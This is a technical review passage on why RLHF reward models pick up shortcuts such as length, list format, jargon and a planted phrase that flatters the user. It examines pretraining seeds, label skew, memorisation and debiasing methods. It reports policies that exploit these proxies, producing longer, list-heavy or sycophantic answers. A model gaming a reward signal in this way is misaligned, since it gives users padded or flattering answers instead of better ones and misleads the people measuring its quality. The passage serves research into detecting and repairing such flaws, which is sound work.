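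The results for ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models, show that at least some of the inherited differences are errors. When five models share one backbone, their average has a variance of $\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_F^2/5$ around the common part, where $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ are the variances of the pretraining and fine-tuning deviations. When each model has a different backbone, the variance falls to $(\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_F^2)/5$. If the pretraining deviations make a reward model choose worse answers, an ensemble with five backbones should therefore choose better answers than an ensemble with one.

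When the 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the pick beat an ordinary summary from the same policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. For the best of 32 assistant replies, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Each pretrained model therefore led to some errors that repeated fine-tuning on the same pairs did not average out.

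The judge in these comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have made some of the same errors. The team therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data. The ensemble with different pretraining seeds still did significantly better on summaries. The two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant replies, as expected, since the pretraining seed has its smallest share there.

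### Shortcuts that the reward models had in common

Averaging an ensemble cannot remove an error in $m$. To look for such errors, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against each of five 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds, and against the average of the five. They found that the policies' text differed sharply from the preference data in several ways.

The share of assistant replies in list format rose to roughly 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies used it. The Reddit summaries from the ensemble's policy doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post, and Reddit summaries also became much longer with the individual members. The news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers with every member.

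The news result provides little evidence about proxies, because a model that correctly judges factual consistency could also favour short summaries. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its source. The problem may be rewarding consistency alone.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the text far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. This explains why the models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong score, but not why they give higher scores to lists or long summaries. All three sources could produce such agreement.

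Simplicity bias in the text sense predicts the same shortcuts for every pretraining seed. Length fits this prediction well. List format is also simple, since the researchers detected it with a regular expression (a short pattern for matching text). But simplicity bias only selects among cues that help predict the labels, and list format did not obviously help predict them.

Correlations in the labels can explain the longer summaries and the copying, because preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more. Reinforcement learning could then have amplified these small preferences. The list result is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since a cue that is equally common in chosen and rejected answers should get no weight when considered alone.

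However, even a small difference could have been enough. The earlier formula for the best possible RLHF policy applies with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The list experiment used $\lambda = 0.05$. If list format adds $\delta$ to the score and changes nothing else about the reply, the odds of a list rise by a factor of $e^{\delta/0.05}$. Raising the probability of a list from 8% to 50% takes an 11.5-fold rise in the odds, so $\delta$ needs to be only about 0.12.

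A reward model would learn a $\delta$ of that size if lists won 53% of the pairs with exactly one list. If list format occurs independently in the two replies, about 15% of pairs have exactly one list. Lists would then make up 8.45% of chosen replies and 7.55% of rejected ones, both of which round to 8%. The calculation assumes that the policy started at 8%, trained on unscaled scores and reached the optimum, so it shows only that the published rates do not rule out a correlation. Counting how often the list won in these pairs would be a much sharper test.

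The labels could also have favoured lists indirectly. If raters preferred replies with several concrete suggestions, the reward models may have learned to reward those replies, and the policy may have learned to use lists as an easy way to give several suggestions.

A prior common to all seeds could also be responsible, because all five backbones had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same corpus. Some evidence suggests that separate pretraining runs produce similar representations. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining seeds of Pythia, a family of next-token predictors, at each of five sizes. Probes based on description length gave similar results across seeds for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and sentiment. Yet the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's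 kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Salience may therefore be much the same across seeds even when behaviour differs, though none of the seven tasks tested length or list format.

Only three of the five reward models led to about 50% lists, which is evidence against any account in which all seeds should behave alike. Chance must have affected the result during pretraining, reward-model training or reinforcement learning. The three may also have agreed because all the assistant policies started from the same small PaLM 2 model. If that model could easily shift towards lists, reward models with only a slight preference for them could all have produced the same result. Scoring matched replies with and without list format would test the reward models directly.

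Agreement among reward models does not even establish that they share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by writing each score as the answer's true quality plus the model's error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves every score unchanged. The scores alone therefore can't show whether a shared preference for long summaries is a mistake or whether long summaries are better. Determining that requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings of answers matched for content.

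A slight correlation in the labels, amplified by reinforcement learning, is enough to explain the longer summaries, although the other two sources may have contributed. The preference for list format is more likely to be inherited, but there is little evidence that it is.

### What later studies add

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with current reward models. The closest in subject is *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), which describes ten reward models built on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B as independently trained. On each of four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged more than 4. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers also varied considerably across models, so the models differed by more than a constant offset.

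But the ten models shared one backbone, according to an appendix. The researchers trained a single reward model, then froze its backbone, added nine more heads and trained all ten heads in parallel. Neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning of the backbone varied, and the heads appear to have seen the same batches in the same order. The heads' disagreement therefore mostly reflects their random starting values.

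The heads' starting weights may have changed little during training. The heads trained for 2,060 steps with AdamW at a learning rate that started no higher than 0.00001 and then decayed, so each weight could move by only about 0.01. Starting weights in a head of this width are typically about that size or larger. It is worth checking whether the heads have converged before treating disagreement between reward models as evidence of underspecification.

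*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judges built on Qwen2.5 7B and trained with the same reinforcement learning but different seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same collection. This agrees with the T5 finding that models from a single backbone make more similar errors. However, the result comes from one pair of seeds, and these are prompted judges, which may not behave like reward models with a scoring head.

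*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) examines how the pretraining seed affects later fine-tuning. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one to calculate a new kind of angle. The fine-tuning examples never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. On test questions that combined them, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models, although the final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. They also tried 14 fine-tuning seeds on each of seven models. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except for models near the boundary between success and failure.

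They then trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal states, before and during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the combined questions rose to 27% and 28%. Imitating the good model's output probabilities instead did not improve accuracy, even though the outputs became more alike. In Pythia-160M, copying a good seed's deep-layer states raised accuracy from 22% to 40% on a task that required combining two facts. A control that only kept the model close to its own original states reached 26%.

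These results suggest that the pretraining seed may affect a reward model more through what the backbone represents than through the leanings visible in its output probabilities. The evidence is only an analogy, because the tasks had correct answers and involved no preferences. Yang and Park could not identify which property of the representation made the difference. They also could not trace the difference to one part of the seed, since neither the initial weights alone nor the data order alone predicted success.

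The T5 experiment also leaves out differences between pretraining corpora, so any link between lists and good answers that the models learned from web text would be part of $m$. Detecting it would require pretraining the same architecture on different text. T5 is a poor match for current backbones. The Pythia runs are closer, and all ten seeds are public at each size, but the largest model has only 410 million parameters. Two of the ten runs at that size had spikes in their training loss and unusual accuracy, so a reward-model study should report results with and without them. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but these are not public.

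Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so anyone could rebuild the 25 reward models and measure how much each relies on length when quality is held constant. The answer would be rough, because five pretraining runs give only five independent draws. If length reliance is normally distributed across runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value. With ten runs, as in Pythia, it is 0.7 to 1.8 times.

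## Which preference pairs a reward model learns first, and which it only memorises

A reward model fits some preference pairs earlier in training than others, and researchers can track this within a single run. If fine-tuning picks up the easiest cue first, and that cue is length, the model should soon score the winning answer well above the losing one in pairs where the longer answer won. Where the shorter answer won, it should at first score the losing answer higher, and it can correct this only by learning a harder cue or by memorising the pairs one at a time.

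The two-cue example puts numbers on this. Length is three times as salient as correctness, the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs and the correct answer wins 80%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score gaps are:

| Chosen answer | Share of pairs | Gap after one step | Gap at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 48% | 0.12 | 1.79 |
| Short, correct | 32% | −0.06 | 0.98 |
| Long, wrong | 12% | 0.06 | −0.98 |
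| Short, wrong | 8% | −0.12 | −1.79 |

The model at first misranks pairs whose chosen answer is short and correct, then ranks them correctly once correctness outweighs length, so it can fit them late without memorising anything. Where the chosen answer is wrong, neither length nor correctness helps at convergence, and a larger network could fit those pairs only by memorising them. If correctness were too weak a signal to learn in the available training time, the model would have to memorise the pairs with short, correct answers too. Telling whether late-fitted pairs were learned or memorised therefore requires testing the model on pairs it has not trained on.

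The gaps also show that the reward model relied less on length as training continued. After one step, the longer answer was the preferred one in every pair with a positive gap and in none with a negative gap. At convergence, it was the preferred one in 60% of both groups.

### How closely scores follow length

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and had it score 4,000 answers from an instruction-tuned model. The scores rose strongly with length. But the answers were presumably to many different prompts, so part of the correlation could reflect the arbitrary constant included in all of a prompt's scores.

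Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, avoided that problem by sampling eight answers to each prompt and correlating length with score within each set of eight. They used three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack treats upvotes on technical answers as preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one under instructions designed to make that answer worse. They also trained a reward model on a balanced version of each dataset, dropping pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference.

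| Dataset | Longer answer won | Accuracy | Length correlation | Accuracy, balanced data | Length correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Labels that lean only slightly towards long answers can still produce a strong correlation between length and score, because a correlation does not measure how much length moves the score. A reward model that used only length, and gave it a tiny weight, would have a correlation close to 1. On WebGPT, where the labels lean least and the correlation is highest, the reward model was right on only 61.5% of held-out pairs. It had apparently learned little besides length, so length could dominate its scores without having more weight than the labels justify.

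Balancing answer lengths removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it on RLCD. All of these reward models were built on Llama-7B, so a general bias towards long answers in that base model should have shown up on all three datasets. The correlation on RLCD more likely comes from something about that dataset. For instance, its preferred answers may be more detailed at any given length, and more detailed answers are usually longer when new ones are sampled. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which suggests that it learned no other cue to replace length.

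The correlation between length and reward can also be negative. It was about −0.3 when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data. They point out that short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. The preference data therefore seem to determine the direction of the correlation, although this comparison changed the prompts as well as the labels.

The reward model's reliance on length carried over to the assistant. Reinforcement learning against the WebGPT reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained. Few answers overlapped in length, so the team repeated the experiment with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Answers then averaged 120 tokens, and 15% of the gain remained.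 On Stack, over half of the gain remained in both versions of the experiment.

### Confidence on individual pairs

To see where the length reliance came from, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs (passes over the data) and recorded every training pair's score gap after each epoch. They averaged each pair's gap over epochs two to five and called this the model's confidence. They then grouped the pairs into bins by confidence and calculated how often the longer answer was the preferred one in each bin.

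Confidence was near zero for most pairs, so the reward models had learned little about them even after five epochs. In the remaining pairs, confidence rose almost in proportion to how often the longer answer had won. The models mostly ordered pairs correctly by a wide margin when the chosen answer was the longer one. When they were confidently wrong, they had nearly always scored a longer, rejected answer higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

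This is much closer to the gaps after one step in the two-cue example than to those at convergence. After several epochs of training, other cues had still not overtaken length. The researchers suggest that a small set of easy pairs that favour long answers may have a disproportionate effect on training.

They tested this idea by removing pairs from RLCD and retraining. When they removed the middle of the distribution, the remaining pairs produced a plot of the same shape. When they removed the easy pairs, confidence collapsed towards zero, much as it had on WebGPT. The reward model evidently learned much of what it knew from the easy pairs, but that includes anything useful in them as well as length.

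The experiment cannot show which pairs the reward model learned first. Singhal and colleagues left out the first epoch because it was noisy and averaged the other four, which hides any change between them. A pair the model fits in epoch two could have the same average as one it fits in epoch four. Their result is good evidence that reward models fit length-consistent pairs more strongly, but only indirect evidence that they fit them earlier.

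Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the order itself. They used direct preference optimisation, in which the score of an answer is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point and $\beta$ is a constant. Each of 300 held-out pairs counted as learned at the earliest step after which its score gap stayed above 0.4 for the rest of training. No model trained on these pairs, so the order of the training data could not directly determine when a pair was learned.

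They repeated this with four language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma families, using ten training subsets for each model. The order was similar across the 40 runs. It is less clear how similar it was between families, because the text describes the order as consistent across models, while the main figure's caption limits this to runs of the same model.

Mislabelling does not seem to be the main reason that some pairs are hard. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the training pairs, and performance did not recover. Larger models also benefited from more of the difficult data. Qwen2.5 performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data at 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81% at 14 billion. Larger models may represent the harder cues more clearly, though they also differ from smaller models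 in many other ways.

The main analysis did not relate learning order to answer length, and doing so would require accounting for the score's own dependence on length. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so long answers can reach large positive or negative scores more easily than short ones, and a pair could cross the 0.4 threshold early for that reason alone. Repeating the measurement with a reward head, which computes the score from one hidden state, would avoid this.

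### Which pairs need memorising

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated memorised pairs from learned ones by training reward models with and without each pair. They drew 25 training subsets from a dataset and trained a reward model on each, so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. All of a user's pairs stayed together, which prevented a model from learning that user's tastes from other pairs. The counterfactual memorisation of a pair is

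$$\text{CM} = \bar p_{\text{trained}} - \bar p_{\text{held out}}$$

where $\bar p_{\text{trained}}$ is the average probability that the 20 models trained on the pair give to the chosen answer, and $\bar p_{\text{held out}}$ is the average for the other five. Here are three pairs with invented probabilities:

| Pair | Trained on | Held out | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer is long and the rejected one short | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
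| The chosen answer is short and the rejected one long | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| The two answers are almost the same | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The models get the first pair right whether or not they have trained on it, so they must be using something they learned from other pairs. On the second pair, the general rule gives the wrong answer, and training on the pair reverses that answer. The models can barely order the third pair, yet it has the same CM as the first, so the study analysed both probabilities as well as their difference.

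The study used two datasets. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs from 1,400 users, who rated answers from 1 to 100. Answers to a user's opening prompt came from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of Community has 137,000 pairs from 770 users, and all the answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Each reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B and was trained with LoRA for three epochs, which was deliberately too long. Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the training pairs began to repeat. Reward models trained for the usual single epoch probably memorise less, so they would misrank more of the pairs that contradict their general rules.

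Verhoeven and colleagues then described every answer with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and compliance with the request, and added information about the users and the conversations. From the differences between the chosen and rejected answers, a small neural network predicted the three quantities for pairs it had not seen. The share of variance it explained, $R^2$, was:

| Quantity | PRISM | Community |
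|---|---|---|
| Probability when trained on | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability when held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The researchers used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among its inputs, to see which features mattered. On both datasets, length and related measures of complexity contributed about twice as much to the held-out probability as to the trained one. The reward models tended to get a pair right without training on it when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, and to need training on that pair when it was shorter or simpler. A separate analysis of the backbone's representations found a similar pattern for PRISM, where the pairs with the highest CM had short chosen answers, some of a single word.

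A simplicity account predicts this, but the evidence for length is weaker than the overall $R^2$ values suggest. Alone, the complexity features explained at most 1% of the variance in any of the three quantities. They appeared important only in combination with the other features, so their importance depends on how well the larger regression describes the reward models.

Compliance worked in a similar way. The models generalised well when the chosen answer complied with the request and the rejected one did not. They did much worse when users preferred a refusal. On PRISM, a disclaimer in the chosen answer was also associated with high CM. The reward models seem to have learned that complying is good and then memorised the exceptions.

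On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given this information directly, but they could infer it from style. When the answer from the generally less popular model had won, they performed moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and far worse on held-out pairs. Their ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking, which is good evidence that the direction of this shortcut came from the preference data. In Community, one model wrote all the answers, so this cue was not available.

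Community had a different artefact, with high CM for pairs from users with no more than secondary education. The reward models predicted these users' preferences badly when the pairs were held out of training. Nearly all of these users joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no clear difference from other users in their English or choice of topics.

The other main finding is that, on PRISM, the probability for trained pairs rose steadily with the difference between the user's two ratings, while the probability for held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because a good reward model should use general rules for pairs with a clear winner and memorise only the difficult ones.

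The finding appears in both datasets, but each has a confound. The PRISM training loss included the difference in ratings, so training treated clear-cut pairs differently by design. Community had no ratings, so the researchers estimated how clear a preference was from the choices of different users who saw the same prompt. Users received a ready-made opening prompt only about 2% of the time, so this estimate may partly reflect which pairs had shared prompts.

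Verhoeven and colleagues say all these results are associations and do not establish what causes a reward model to memorise a pair. They also note that five held-out runs per pair leave the held-out probability quite noisy.

### Why the order does not identify the source

A reward model that learns length first and memorises the exceptions may do so because counting words is simple, because its backbone already represented length clearly, or because the labels favour length more consistently than anything else. Early in training, a lead caused by salience looks much the same as one caused by the labels. In the two-cue example, length led by 3 to 1 after one step because it was more salient. If the two cues were equally salient, but the longer answer won 90% of the pairs and the correct answer 60%, length would lead by 4 to 1 because of the labels.

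Singhal and colleagues counted how often the longer answer was preferred. Counting how often the correct answer was preferred is harder because someone has to judge which answers are correct. Even with both counts, the learning curve could show only that length was easy for that backbone to use, not whether pretraining made it easy.

The studies that looked at surface cues in reward models did not compare learning across different kinds of backbone:

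| Study | Backbones | Measurement for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | LLaMA and BLOOMZ, 7B | None |
| Singhal and colleagues | Llama 7B; Llama 2 13B for accuracy only | Average score gap over epochs two to five |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Probability when trained on and when held out |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | Change in score gap after neutralising surface features |
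| Gao and colleagues | Four models from three families, without a reward head | Step at which a held-out pair is learned |

Verhoeven and colleagues checked their results with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, and the new results for individual pairs correlated strongly with the original ones. They chose a model from the same family to separate the effect of size from differences in pretraining. The check therefore makes the findings more robust but doesn't test whether reward models inherit shortcuts from pretraining.

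Their training procedure also makes it hard to separate the effects of pretraining from those of the preference data. Before adding the reward head, they trained Llama-3.2-1B for one epoch to imitate the chosen answers. If those answers tended to be long or compliant, the model could have learned to favour such answers before reward training began. In a probe run at that point, this tendency would look inherited from pretraining, although it came from the preference data. To measure the effect of pretraining, they would have to probe the model before the imitation step.

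Liu and colleagues calculated how much each preference pair depends on surface features and weighted the pairs accordingly during training. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, a 4B reward model trained without this method scored 69.0%. With the method, the model scored 66.4% when they calculated dependence once before training, 67.7% when they calculated it once after a short warm-up, and 73.1% when they recalculated it throughout training. They conclude that reliance on shortcuts takes shape during fine-tuning, but this result is about timing and is not evidence against inheritance from pretraining.

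That conclusion is plausible, but the reward head usually starts from random values, so a score calculated before training cannot show how easily a trained head could read length from the backbone. Reliance on a shortcut always has to form during fine-tuning, because the scores are not meaningful before then. Results from later in training show that the pairs most affected by surface cues change as the model learns, so a single measurement can miss much of the process.

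### Repeating the curves on several backbones

If several backbones train on the same labelled pairs, any difference in learning order must come from the backbones or from how training acts on them. To test whether salience explains the difference, an experimenter would first measure how easily length and the competing cue can be extracted from each frozen backbone, then use the ratio of the two measurements to predict which reward models will rely on length for longest.

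The curves should come from held-out pairs in which the cues conflict, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. A reward model cannot have memorised these pairs, so its accuracy rises above 50% only when the better cue outweighs length in most of them. If this crossover comes later in backbones where length is easier to extract relative to correctness, that would support the inherited-salience account. If backbones that differ in extractability cross over at the same point, the cues' simplicity in the text is a better explanation. The measurements have to start within the first epoch, which Singhal and colleagues left out.

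Some backbones learn faster than others at the same learning rate, which would move the crossing point for every cue. Recording when each model learns pairs on which length and correctness agree would provide a baseline. Using six backbones instead of four would also reduce the probability that the predicted and observed rankings match perfectly by chance, from 1 in 24 to 1 in 720.

Gao and colleagues' data could support an easier first test. For each of the four models, one could correlate the step at which the model learned each of the 300 pairs with that pair's difference in length. This would show whether length-consistent pairs are learned first and whether the models differ in this.

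## Changing the data or the representation and watching the shortcut

Repairing a reward model is also a way to test what went wrong with it. Singhal and colleagues balanced answer length in their training pairs, and the correlation between length and score disappeared on two of three datasets, so the labels were at least part of the cause in those two. If a shortcut survives balanced data, or disappears after an edit to the model's internal representation, the backbone or the training method may be responsible. But a repair can also remove a shortcut without reversing its cause.

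### Repairing a planted shortcut

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained on a shortcut they had planted themselves. In their prompts, the user asks a question and tentatively suggests the correct answer. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer in 80% of the pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the rest, so the labels favoured the phrase by design. They then left the data alone and changed the loss:

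$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores among answers in group $m$, where the groups differ in the cue. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The phrase needs only two groups, answers that contain it and answers that don't, while length needs a series of bins.

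The team trained an assistant against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the prompts. The simple penalty lowered this to 62.64%, and a version that compares scores separately among chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 19.78%. The simple penalty probably did worse because chosen answers contain the phrase more often. Even a reward model unaffected by the phrase would therefore give answers containing it higher scores on average, and the simple penalty also penalizes that difference.

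The cause was in the labels, although anyone who saw only the successful repair might blame the original loss. The numbers also depend on the assistant, which began as a model trained to imitate the chosen answers and already tended to open with the phrase, so part of the 92.67% comes from imitation.

### Skew in the labels and skew in the scores

When nobody planted the shortcut, researchers can check whether the labels and the reward model favour the same features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one of these cues, then rewrote that version to remove the cue. Both versions were rewrites, so traces of rewriting could not be mistaken for an effect of the cue. People judged 100 pairs for each cue, with three judgements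 per pair.

The study measured skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the cue, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from that of most raters. It tested four reward models, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3, all trained on preference pairs from the Skywork collection.

The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the verbose version 60.1% of the time. Raters liked structured answers about as often as the models did, and miscalibration was lowest for this cue, so the preference for structure is less of a problem than it looks. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with the raters on more than half of the pairs.

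In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five cues correlated on average at −0.12 with the raters' choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

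For structure and jargon, the labels explain the direction of the preference well. The evidence for amplification is weaker because skew, like the win rates for prefixes, ignores the size of the score gap. In the two-cue example, length has an influence of 0.41 at convergence, which matches the labels exactly. But that model would score the longer of two otherwise identical answers higher every time, so its skew would be 100% even though the labels favour length only 60% of the time. The correlations have the same limitation.

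A fairer test would average the probability the model assigns to the structured answer. If structure alone explained why structured answers won 65.5% of the training pairs, the justified score gap would be $\ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$. It would be smaller if structured answers also tend to be better in other ways. Even the high miscalibration for jargon could come from a small weight on jargon.

### Adding pairs in which the cue loses

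To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the cue and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The chosen answer was still labeled as preferred. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers.

| Cue | Change in miscalibration, percentage points |
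|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and the raters' skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

This did more than balance the data, because the cue loses in every added pair. In the two-cue example, the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs. Adding pairs of this kind would lower length's overall win rate to 50% once they made up a sixth of the data, and to 45% at a quarter, where the reward model would learn to penalise length. The repair can therefore overcome a preference from any source, including the backbone.

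It can also overshoot, which is how Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases. The models' preference for structure had been about as strong as the raters', and their preference for sycophancy somewhat weaker, so there was no excess to remove. Adding the cue to preferred and rejected responses equally often, as Kumar and colleagues did with their prefixes, would be more informative, because a preference that survived such data would be hard to attribute to the labels.

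### Prompted judges as a comparison

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompting each to act as a judge. None of these models has a reward head trained on the Skywork pairs, so a bias they share with the reward models might not come from that training data.

Vagueness is the clearest bias that the judges and the reward models share. Both favoured vague answers much more than the raters did, and the judges were most miscalibrated on vagueness and length. They differed on sycophancy, where the judges preferred the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for the raters and slightly less for the reward models. This is some evidence against a bias toward flattery that any language model would pass on to a reward model built from it.

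However, the comparison can't isolate pretraining, because all three judges are assistants whose developers had trained them on their own preference data. GPT-4o also wrote the answers being judged. Having the purely pretrained Gemma and Llama backbones judge the same pairs would be a better control, although such models follow instructions poorly.

### Length debiasing on two backbones

Most methods aimed at length leave the labels as they are. A length penalty subtracts a constant times the answer's length from its score. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains separate heads for length and quality and uses only the quality head afterwards. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that these methods assume a straight-line relation between length and score. They first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts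 its scores from length alone. The reward model then continues training under the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual preference loss, $\hat r$ is the score predicted from length, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. The two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time.

The experiments used a Qwen and a Gemma backbone and the same 30,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's data. The longer answer was chosen in 58% of the pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out pairs.

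| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: all | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Gemma 2 9B: all | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Fitted curve | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The top row in effect compares two backbones, with length as the cue. The two ordinary reward models were equally accurate when the preferred answer was longer. When it was shorter, the Gemma model was 9 points less accurate than the other and scored slightly below chance. With roughly 2,000 test pairs of this kind, the difference is too large to be sampling noise. This is evidence that the backbone matters, although the backbones also differ in size, and Zhao and colleagues used one learning rate for both and report no spread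 across repeated runs.

The Gemma results also suggest that the ordinary model gave length more weight than the labels justified. If it had given length the right weight, reducing its reliance on length should have lowered its accuracy on test pairs that still favoured long answers. All three methods reduced that reliance, but each raised overall accuracy on those pairs by about a point. The gain is small, and the methods share a test set. The Qwen model's overall accuracy barely changed.

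The fitted curve nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of pair on Gemma and cut it by two-thirds on Qwen, with the labels unchanged. As with the planted phrase, the success of a new loss is weak evidence of where the bias began. The shape of the curve is more informative. Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A preference for longer text that was equally strong at every length would not produce that shape.

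### Deleting a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues edited finished reward models without retraining them. They averaged the hidden states of verbose correct answers and of concise correct answers, took the difference, and scaled it to a unit vector $p$. The edit removes the part of each hidden state that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

They used $\alpha = 1$ except when adjusting how the models treated stated confidence. On the maths problems with concise and verbose solutions, the edit significantly reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions. It worked on both the older model, which rewarded verbosity, and newer models that penalised it.

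The effect also carried over to other data. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the older model's correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a separate test with a direction built from general instructions, the models scored 64 candidate answers to each prompt, and the average size of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the 5-point margin the study had set.

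It is tempting to read this as evidence against the backbone, since the edit changes the representation. But if the reward head is linear, then

$$w^\top h' = \big(w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$$

so editing the hidden state gives exactly the same scores as editing the head's weights. The edit shows that the score depends on a direction associated with length, and fine-tuning could have produced either the direction or the head's use of it. A more telling experiment would compute $p$ from the backbone before fine-tuning and check whether deleting that direction removes as much of the bias.

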